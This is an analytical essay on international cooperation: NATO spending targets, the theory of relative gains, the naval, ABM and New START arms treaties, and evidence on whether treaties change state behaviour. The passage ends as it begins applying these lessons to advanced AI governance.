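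NATO's July tables put three allies below the target after all: the Czech Republic at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. ICDS explains that the earlier figures came from governments' spending plans and the revised ones from official data on actual spending. Albania's first figure was exactly 2 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, so the revision cut it by about a quarter.

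A government can miss its spending plan innocently, for example because a supplier delivers late and the payment slips into the next year. But a public ranking also gives governments a reason to publish optimistic plans, since the correction comes months later and attracts less attention. The same caution applies to the 2026 figures, which show Albania and the Czech Republic back above 2 per cent and Slovenia at 1.61 per cent. Slovenia's new government, however, says it plans to spend more than 2 per cent.

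### What made spending rise?

The timing suggests that members raised spending in response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CSIS calculates that spending by Europe and Canada rose by 33 per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2022 (less than 4 per cent a year) and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025 (about 15 per cent a year). Only seven members met the target in 2022, eight years after the Wales summit. Part of the later increase may come from Finland and Sweden, which NATO's totals include only from when they joined, in 2023 and 2024.

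Russia annexed Crimea in the same year that NATO members made the Wales pledge, so a simple comparison of spending before and after 2014 cannot separate their effects. TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?* describes how Jens Krüger and Michael Neugart compared each ally that borders Russia or Ukraine with a combination of other allies that had similar economies and military spending before 2014. By 2022, the border countries were spending about 1 percentage point of GDP more than this comparison predicted.

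The border countries and the less exposed allies had made the same pledge, so the pledge alone cannot explain the gap between them. Krüger and Neugart compared the less exposed allies with OECD countries outside NATO and found that these allies had not reduced their spending. The gap was therefore not widened by allies cutting their budgets because the border countries were doing more. Germany, for example, hardly increased its defence spending as a share of GDP after Russia annexed Crimea, but it did not cut it either.

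In *Pledge and Forget?*, Becker (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the pledge by comparing Denmark and Norway, which had made it, with Finland and Sweden, which were not yet NATO members. All four had reason to worry about Russia, so a difference between the pairs is more likely to come from NATO. He concluded that the pledge had raised spending, particularly on new equipment, because NATO gives allies many opportunities to influence one another's defence plans.

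Four countries are a small sample, and Becker was working at the US mission to NATO when the allies made the pledge, so he may be inclined to see it as a success. But the spending figures also suggest that the target mattered. The first estimates for 2025 put Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania all at exactly 2 per cent. So many countries would hardly have reached the same figure without a target, although Albania's figure shows that the target partly affected what countries reported.

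The cost of complying mattered too. *Setting targets* (Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck, 2025) borrowed a theory from research on environmental agreements, which predicts that a country will do more if it is vulnerable to the problem and can reduce it cheaply. The paper found that vulnerability to security threats and the cost of meeting the target affected how readily allies agreed to the Wales pledge and how far they complied with it, a pattern the ozone treaty also fits.

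### Did doubts about American protection help?

In theory, an ally should spend more if it trusts its protector less. If Little Atlantis believed that only two of Big Atlantis's seven brigades would come to its aid, it would buy a third brigade itself. NATO's treaty leaves some room for such doubt. It treats an attack on one member as an attack on all but, as Plümper and Neumayer point out, requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

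DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) found evidence for this effect. Countries with alliances tended to spend less on their armed forces when the United States signalled support. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that weaker signals would lead them to spend more.

Public criticism seems to work less well. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared American presidents' statements about allies with what those allies then spent, and concluded that negative statements were at best ineffective and might even worsen burden-sharing in the long run. Allies had heard complaints about low spending before, and may have learned that the United States would go on defending them anyway.

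Both studies predate Trump's return to office in 2025, when he hinted that the United States might leave NATO. Spending by Europe and Canada then grew faster than at any time since the Wales pledge, but the war in Ukraine was continuing and the allies had just agreed on a higher target, which could also explain the increase. Canada, which had spent well under 2 per cent for decades, reached the target in the year that Trump was talking about making it the 51st American state. Russia's full-scale invasion was already three years old by then, so American behaviour seems the more likely trigger.

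The United States has since tried to add a penalty for missing the target. In June 2026 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets. If he meant the alliance's common budget, the threat is small. CSIS puts that budget at about €4.6 billion in 2025, of which the United States pays about 15 per cent, or €0.7 billion. Hegseth also announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, which could worry allies far more.

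Distance from Russia and public finances still account for much of the difference in defence spending between allies. CEPA's *European NATO’s Warriors and Peaceniks* groups Germany and Poland with the Nordic and Baltic countries as the most determined spenders, and quotes an analyst who blames distance and high public debt for slower progress in Britain, France and Italy. An American withdrawal would threaten all of these countries, but it would not make higher spending easier for those with heavy debts.

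### Does more spending mean stronger forces?

A spending target set as a share of GDP is easy to check, because NATO has published figures based on a common definition of defence spending since 1963 and most allies' budgets are public. Rivals negotiating arms limits rarely have such good information about one another.

But this figure measures what a country spends, not what its forces can do. NATO counts military pensions, for example, which Pestrin (2025), in *NATO's 5% Target*, says have distorted the figures. The share can also rise without extra spending. A country with a GDP of €1,000 billion and a defence budget of €19 billion spends 1.9 per cent. If a recession reduces its GDP to €950 billion, the same budget meets the 2 per cent target.

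The rule that a fifth of the budget should go on equipment was meant to help with this problem. CSIS reports that the average share members spend on equipment rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to nearly 32 per cent in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60 to 35 per cent. So the allies have probably done more than change their accounting. But equipment spending is also an input, and if many governments order the same missiles at once, some of the money may just raise the price.

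An article in War on the Rocks defends the spending target, arguing that allies that spend more generally have more military capability. It adds that governments claiming to get better value should publish unclassified measures of what their forces can do. This is a fair challenge to Spain, whose argument depends on that claim.

NATO does set capability targets, which specify the forces each ally should provide. In June 2025 defence ministers agreed on new ones that include a fivefold increase in air and missile defence. But the national targets are largely secret, so the public can't use them to judge whether Spain or any other ally is doing enough. Doug Lute, who was US ambassador to NATO during the Wales summit, says in FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024) that the summit also produced some measures of output. They attracted much less attention than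 the 2 per cent target.

The new 1.5 per cent category is much easier to stretch. It covers infrastructure, computer networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry, "among other things". A government that already spends 1.2 per cent of GDP on railways, ports and networks that an army might use could relabel that spending and report most of the 1.5 per cent without buying anything new. In 2025 some Italian politicians suggested counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. A pledge to spend a fixed share on AI safety would create the same temptation to relabel spending.

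According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 allies are expected to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline in 2026, but only five are expected to meet the guideline for core defence. So many governments are unlikely to have found that much new money within about a year of the pledge. ICDS notes that NATO's official spending figures leave out the 1.5 per cent category, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the investment is new.

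## When do rivals refuse a deal because the other side would gain more?

A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it if a rival would gain more and could use that advantage to threaten or attack it. Rivals have still limited some of their most powerful weapons, usually when both sides' gains looked fairly balanced and each could see what the other was building. Treaties on battleships, missile defences and nuclear missiles each stayed in force for 13 to 30 years. All three broke down after at least one side came to see them as a disadvantage.

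### How this differs from free-riding

A free-rider wants an agreement to exist but wants others to bear the burden, whereas a state that worries about relative gains may prefer no agreement at all, even if it would lose nothing by joining. A trade penalty can make free-riding unprofitable, but a state that fears its rival's growing strength may accept the penalty.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this argument into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). With no world government to protect it, a state can't be sure that today's partner won't become an enemy, so he thought its main aim was to stop others getting ahead. In his formula, the value of a deal to a state is:

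own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap. Grieco thought *k* was above zero even between allies, and higher between long-standing enemies. Suppose a deal would give one state a gain of 3 and its rival a gain of 5.

| *k* | Value to the state that gains 3 | Value to the state that gains 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
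| 2 | −1 | 9 |

The state that gains less accepts the deal when *k* is 1 and refuses it when *k* is 2. But if its rival hands over 1 of its 5, both gain 4, and the deal is worth 4 to each whatever the value of *k*. Negotiators can therefore sometimes prevent a refusal by dividing the gains more equally.

Equal gains don't remove the danger of cheating, though. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both limit their weapons, but if one secretly keeps building, it gains 5 and the other loses 1. If *k* is zero, cheating is worth 2 more than complying. If *k* is 1, the cheat also values its lead of 6, so cheating is worth 11 to it, or 8 more than complying. The victim also counts that gap, so its outcome is worth −7 to it instead of −1. Rivals therefore have more reason to cheat than friendly states do, and more to fear from being cheated, so they need better verification.

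Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula does not match Grieco's description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives the deal a positive value of 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect, although the formula seems more realistic than the description, since states often accept somewhat unequal deals.

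His other, more damaging objection is that a state has to compare a deal with what would happen without it. If a common enemy would otherwise destroy it, for example, a state may join an alliance that benefits its partner far more. This comparison mattered a great deal in the naval talks of 1921.

### Does the problem shrink when more states are involved?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose the state that gains 3 is one of six, and compares itself with the average of the other five. Its partner gains 5 and the other four gain nothing, so the average is 1 and the state comes out 2 ahead. With a *k* of 2, the deal is worth 7 to it, instead of −1 when there were only two states. If it refused, it would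 avoid falling behind its partner but lose its lead over the other four.

This holds only if the state cares about its gains relative to all five others. If it fears only its partner, the deal is still worth −1. Snidal himself thought relative gains might still matter where a few states dominate.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two of Snidal's assumptions. He thought states compare their gains in percentage terms, and that new states now mostly appear when an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still block cooperation in many situations even as the number of states rises.

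### Does it matter only when a lead can be turned into force?

Grieco treated concern for relative gains as inherent to states. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that it depends on their situation. A state can let its rival gain more if war would be too damaging to be a realistic option. Otherwise, the rival might use its lead to attack.

A simplified version of this argument shows where *k* could come from. Suppose a state cares only about its own gains and a deal would give it 3, but its rival's lead creates some chance of a successful attack, in which the state would lose 10. If the chance is 20 per cent, the state expects to lose 2, so the deal is worth 1. If the chance is 40 per cent, it expects to lose 4, so the deal is worth −1. These values match the table's for a *k* of 1 and 2. If there is no chance of an attack, the deal is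 worth 3.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, agrees with Powell. It argues that the older debate was about which preferences to assume, so evidence could never settle it. It adds that optimists about cooperation often cite the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players are assumed to survive each round. The threat of future punishment won't deter a state that can eliminate its rival now.

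The three political scientists continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco found Powell's model useful but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. He was harsher on Snidal, saying that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on those assumptions.

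### What evidence is there?

Most of the evidence comes from trade, where relative gains seem to matter but rarely decide the outcome. Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022) reports a 2018 survey of 1,733 Americans about proposals to change import limits. Some read that removing the limits would benefit both the United States and China, and others also read that China would gain significantly more. Average support, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4.40 in the first group and 3.69 in the second. When the other country was unnamed, support fell only from 4.89 to 4.59, which could be due to chance.

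This fits Powell's argument, since Americans were more likely to see China than an unnamed country as a threat. But even respondents who knew that China would gain more tended to favour the deal. They also didn't want to hurt China for its own sake, since support for import limits fell when people learned that Chinese losses would exceed American gains. Governments may be more suspicious than the public.

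Yeung and Quek also review earlier research. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them, as Powell would expect, because a trading partner's extra wealth is less dangerous when the partner is an ally. But Michael Mastanduno found signs that American officials pursued relative gains in trade policy in the late 1980s, when their main worry was Japan, an ally. This supports Grieco's view that *k* is above zero even among friends.

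Snidal's result rests mainly on mathematics. Nearly every country has joined the ozone and climate treaties, which fits his result but fits Powell's argument equally well, because a country can't easily turn a thicker ozone layer into military power.

Concerns about relative gains still arise in climate talks. In 1997 the US Senate voted against limits that exempted developing countries, partly for fear of losing industry to competitors such as China. In the tax talks, some European governments worried that the American exemption would put their own companies at a disadvantage to American ones.

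Refused deals would test the theory best, but they leave fewer records than treaties do. A likely example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to build one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one interpretation, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only once each could destroy the other. The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse in 1946, including its dislike of foreign inspectors.

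### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. The United States proposed stopping construction for ten years and fixing the three navies' strength in the ratio 5:5:3, according to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 set these limits on total tonnage, as published in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

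| | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage, which its planners thought would be enough to defeat a fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. It got 60 per cent, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

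Japan had two good reasons to accept. The United States could afford to build many more ships, so an arms race might have left Japan with much less than 60 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

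The other reason was a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, so its fleet would have had to fight far from a major port. The freeze did not cover Japan's main islands. Japan therefore accepted fewer ships in return for a better position in its own region, so the deal was much more balanced than the tonnages alone.

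American codebreakers were also secretly reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, which helped the US negotiators hold out for the lowest figure Japan would accept (NSA's *The Black Chamber*, 2021).

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Its members had to give one another details of new ships, and naval attachés and newspapers supplied further information. This worked fairly well for counting battleships, because each took years to build in a large shipyard. A ship's exact weight was harder to check, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed. The treaty also set no limit on the total number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead until another treaty set one in 1930.

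Any member could end the treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* recounts that Britain and the United States refused Japan's demand for equality with them, and that Japan then walked out of the next naval conference in London. The limits expired on 31 December 1936.

Japan's economy had not improved enough to justify this decision. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, argued that the country could not afford to confront Britain and the United States, and said he would resist higher naval spending even without a treaty. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936 (The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*). He was right about the economics, since in 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet that Japan could not hope to match.

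But Japan's aims had changed. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan's leaders increasingly expected to expand by force. A ratio that was acceptable for defending Japan was much less attractive to a government that might have to fight the American navy to conquer its neighbours. This is close to what Powell's theory predicts.

According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, British and American leaders were not especially alarmed, because they expected to win any naval race. The historian Stephen Pelz later concluded that the race led to Pearl Harbor.

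### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. Such defences could have made a nuclear attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side can shoot down 200. This would hardly help if the other side attacked first with all 1,000. But if the side with defences attacked first and destroyed 800 warheads on the ground, it could stop the remaining 200. The other side would have to build more missiles to be sure it could retaliate.

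The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each area, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number of areas to one. The Soviet Union chose to protect Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down within a few months of completing it.

The two sides had different reasons to think this was balanced. The Soviet Union avoided a race in a technology where the United States was probably ahead, while the United States avoided a costly system that new Soviet missiles might have overwhelmed. A separate agreement that year froze the number of missile launchers at a considerably higher level for the Soviet Union than for the United States. American negotiators accepted this because the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. The US Senate nevertheless asked that no future treaty set lower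 limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union; equal limits were easier to defend in public than a complicated balance of different strengths.

Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Satellite checks were possible because a missile defence system needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The treaty survived, partly because both sides could see that the radar was not yet working.

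In December 2001, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had put a country's supreme interests at risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes President Bush's explanation that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". He was mainly thinking of countries such as North Korea, which the treaty did not bind. A limit between two rivals can therefore break down because of a third country, even if neither has cheated.

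Russia was also much poorer than the Soviet Union had been and could not quickly build a rival missile defence system, so the United States had less to lose by ending the limits on such systems. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and later developed new weapons designed to get past American defences.

### New START

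The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to replace a 1991 treaty that had expired the previous year. It set the same limits for both sides: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Within these limits each side could choose its own mix, so Russia could rely more on land-based missiles and the United States more on submarines. Both met the limits by the deadline in February 2018.

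Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, so New START let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its nose to show how many warheads it held. The hosts could keep the warheads covered to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

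The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in early 2021, the only extension it allowed, but inspections never resumed. Russia refused to admit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. It accused the United States of breaking the treaty and objected to Western support for Ukraine, though it said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. For its last three years, the treaty still had limits but almost none of the verification that had made them credible.

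In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits of the New START treaty for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two countries reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

Relative gains explain only part of this failure. The war in Ukraine was the immediate cause, and neither side had found the equal limits unfair. But Russia could reasonably fear that inspections would reveal more to an opponent that was arming Ukraine, and the United States had begun to worry about China as a second rival. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks. China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. Equal limits would have allowed it a large build-up, and a freeze would have left it permanently behind.

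China has been expanding its arsenal quickly since then. If China also reached 1,550 deployed warheads, it and Russia would together have 3,100, while the United States would be limited to 1,550. Snidal's result suggests that relative gains matter less as more states are involved, but here a third rival has made agreement harder. No set of limits can give the United States as many warheads as Russia and China combined while also giving each of them as many as the United States.

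## How often do treaties change what states do?

Trade and finance treaties have often achieved at least some of what governments intended, but researchers have found little measurable effect from most other kinds. This evidence is hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join and tend to choose ones they can easily comply with. For the same reason, a few famous agreements are a poor guide to whether a new one would work.

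### The largest review

The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and the precedents discussed so far are a tiny and unusual sample. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to assess the wider record in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022). They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of a treaty quantitatively.

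The team's plan, published in advance as *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by policy area, type of enforcement and study design. This made it harder to pick out a striking pattern after seeing the results.

The results below come from *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, two of the researchers. The treaty counts come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

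| Policy area | Treaties studied | Treaties with enforcement | Measurable intended effect overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Some treaties may have done harm. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

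Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for hearing complaints, overseeing members or making their behaviour more transparent showed no such benefit. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of governments also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text when they have to satisfy more countries.

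Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance. The evidence for this is thin because the apparent benefit of enforcement depends on two environmental agreements, the only ones of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance that had any. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep.

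The difference between trade and other fields may partly reflect the amount of data. The team converted each result to a Z-statistic so that they could combine studies of very different outcomes. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, or standard error. If two treaties each improve something by 10 per cent, with standard errors of 2 and 10 percentage points, their Z-statistics are 5 and 1. Economists have detailed trade figures for many countries over many years, while there are far fewer wars or arms treaties to study. A weak result in security can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that there was too little data to measure its effect.

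The review also covered only treaties with more than two members, so it left out the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. It left out NATO's spending targets and the model rules for the minimum tax because they are not treaties.

A later review, *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies*, is more encouraging. It examined 44 papers and found that environmental provisions in trade agreements generally helped the environment, though this depended on their design. Trade agreements can give a government something to lose if it breaks an environmental promise. But governments that care about the environment may also be more willing to include these provisions.

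### Does high compliance mean that treaties work?

Many international lawyers would find the review's results surprising, because states seem to comply with most of their treaties. Two of these lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993), warned in *On Compliance* that nobody can measure the overall rate. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to convert that record into a compliance rate.

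They nevertheless thought it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply. Governments help write the treaties they join, so the terms usually suit them fairly well. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely, because reweighing the costs and benefits each time would take too much effort. Officials also feel some obligation to obey the law, and a government that breaks an important treaty can expect an angry reaction well beyond the issue concerned.

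On this view, most violations are not deliberate. The wording may be unclear, or a government may not have enough money, staff or control over its companies to comply. Economic and social conditions can also change faster than a government can adapt. The best responses are then to clarify the rules, give technical and financial help, and make each state's behaviour more visible. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

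The illegal CFC-11 production in China fits this account quite well, since the government curbed it without other members imposing trade penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and enforcement rare, but thought this was mostly because treaties asked for so little. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. If the school cuts rehearsals and the orchestra switches to easier pieces, it may make no more mistakes than before, but this doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

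SALT II, the unratified nuclear treaty of 1979, is an example of an agreement that was easy to keep. It required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985, so the United States and the Soviet Union could comply while carrying out much of what they had already planned.

A simple model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other 100 per cent tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of complying. Each country has to threaten to stop cooperating for two rounds after a violation to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to stop forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

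If this is right, penalties should become stronger as the rules in a field become more demanding. Trade followed this pattern. Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic against a country that lost a case and did not change its policy. This system weakened in 2019, when the WTO's appeal body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments. Countries could then avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

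Downs and colleagues admit that some arms treaties that required deep cuts had no formal penalties. START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty caused the whole reduction, because the Soviet Union collapsed that year and Russia could hardly have maintained the old arsenal.

They also reject the idea that violations are mostly innocent, and cite the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it had announced, which unclear wording can't explain. Their American example is less convincing. The United States converted two warships into aircraft carriers that each weighed about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, but it relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. It was debatable whether the clause applied to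 these ships, so the case looks more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

Both explanations are probably right about some violations. Help and clearer rules can fix violations that a government wants to fix, but they won't do much about a government that has decided to cheat. The argument about depth matters more when states are considering a demanding new agreement, because a record of keeping easy promises gives little reason to expect that states will keep hard ones without penalties.

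States can also comply with a binding treaty without solving the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

### Why members look better than non-members

Countries that already intend to do what a treaty requires have the most reason to join it. This selection effect makes it hard to measure how much a treaty changes what states do by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not.

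Suppose the world has 20 countries, and a treaty requires its members to cut a pollutant by 30 per cent. Ten of the countries have a cheap substitute and would have made that cut without the treaty. The other ten have no substitute and plan no cut.

| | Number of countries | Cut in pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute, joined | 8 | 33% |
| Cheap substitute, stayed out | 2 | 30% |
| No substitute, stayed out | 10 | 0% |

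Every member complies with the treaty. Members cut pollution by 33 per cent, but they would have cut it by 30 per cent without the treaty, so the treaty added only 3 percentage points. Comparing members with non-members, who cut pollution by an average of 5 per cent, would put the treaty's effect at 28 points.

Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If repressive governments sign a human rights treaty to improve their image, members may have worse records than non-members even if the treaty helps a little. A treaty can also change the behaviour of non-members. If members' demand makes a clean technology cheaper, for instance, non-members may adopt it too, and comparing the two groups will understate the treaty's effect.

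The review found that treaties have larger effects at signing than at ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. But this could also be a selection effect, because a government may sign just when it has decided to change its policy for other reasons.

### How researchers try to correct for selection

In the pollution example, a researcher could compare members with non-members only among countries that had a cheap substitute. Members in that group cut pollution by 33 per cent and non-members by 30 per cent, which gives the correct answer of 3 percentage points. This method, called matching, works only if the researcher knows what led countries to join and can measure it. Nobody has good data on how determined a government was to act before it signed.

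The best-known dispute about this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which member governments can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made this promise were less likely to restrict payments. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein objected that these governments might have been unlikely to do so anyway.

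Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates countries' decisions to join a treaty together with their later behaviour. If countries that were more willing to join than expected also behaved better than expected, the model attributes some of their good behaviour to a hidden cause of both. She concluded that joining itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how these hidden causes are distributed. When they used matching, they still found that the promise changed behaviour. They also pointed out that a treaty can attract countries that are already willing and still influence them, as in the pollution example. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how large the influence is, and the estimates depended heavily on the method.

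Another approach is to find something that makes a country more likely to join a treaty but has no other connection to the outcome, such as an unusually easy ratification procedure. Simmons used this kind of method to study the Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* reports that she found weak evidence that ratifying it raised measles vaccination, and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

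Researchers can also build an artificial comparison country from a weighted mix of real ones that followed the same path before the treaty. Krüger and Neugart use this idea to compare NATO's border countries with similar allies. The method depends on having enough suitable countries for the mix, which is a problem for treaties that nearly every country joined at about the same time.

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these difficulties but makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from a long-term trend. If a human rights score rises by one point a year everywhere, a country will score ten points higher a decade after ratifying a treaty, even if the treaty had no effect. Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that such trends may explain why newer studies find that human rights improve after ratification.

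### What can a few famous cases tell us?

These problems are worse for someone reasoning from a handful of precedents. The ozone treaty covered chemicals that had cheap substitutes and were made by a concentrated industry, and it included a trade ban and a fund for poorer countries. Each of these four features could be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and no set of similar treaties covers them all. History alone therefore can't show whether the treaty would have worked without the trade ban.

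People also tend to choose precedents because they succeeded, so they may credit that success to features that less successful treaties share. Governments took much the same route on ozone and climate change, starting with a general convention, relying on scientific panels and adding binding limits later. The 1992 climate convention and Kyoto had far less success, so this route can't explain why the ozone treaty did better.

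Failed negotiations are easier to overlook than failed treaties. If governments try to negotiate ten agreements and complete three, of which two work, the success rate is two thirds among treaties but only one fifth among attempts. Someone deciding whether to start talks on a new problem needs the second figure, but studies of existing treaties can at best provide the first.

Comparing results within a single agreement is often more useful, because the agreement's design can't explain the differences. The ozone treaty worked better for CFCs than for methyl bromide, and NATO members near Russia did more than others to meet their shared pledge. Both cases suggest states' interests matter a great deal, though neither shows how much less states would have done without an agreement.

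Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether a treaty succeeded. Suppose members promise to cut emissions by 10 per cent but cut them by only 5 per cent. Solving the problem would take a 50 per cent cut, and without the treaty emissions would have risen by 20 per cent. This cut is half of what members promised and a tenth of what the problem requires, but emissions are about a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been.

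Critics and defenders of treaties often use different baselines without saying so. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, a reply to Eric Posner's criticism of human rights law, objects that he describes widespread violations but never says what he is comparing the present system with. According to the University of Vienna, Henrik Selin and Noelle Selin propose judging a treaty by how effective its members think it is. Members know what they were trying to achieve, but they have an interest in calling their agreement a success.

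## What kind of collective-action problem is advanced AI?

Advanced AI poses several collective-action problems. Safety research in one country could protect people everywhere, but a single reckless developer could endanger them all. Whether rival states would hold back from building dangerous systems depends mainly on how dangerous they think a race would be, how much they expect the winner to gain, and whether they can see what their rivals are doing.

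### Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

Public goods can depend on total effort, on the weakest contributor or on the best single effort. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this distinction to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The distinction also helps separate four things that states might want from an agreement.

| What is at stake | Does everyone benefit? | Whose effort counts most |
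|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Yes, if developers share the results | The best single effort for a breakthrough, total effort for routine testing |
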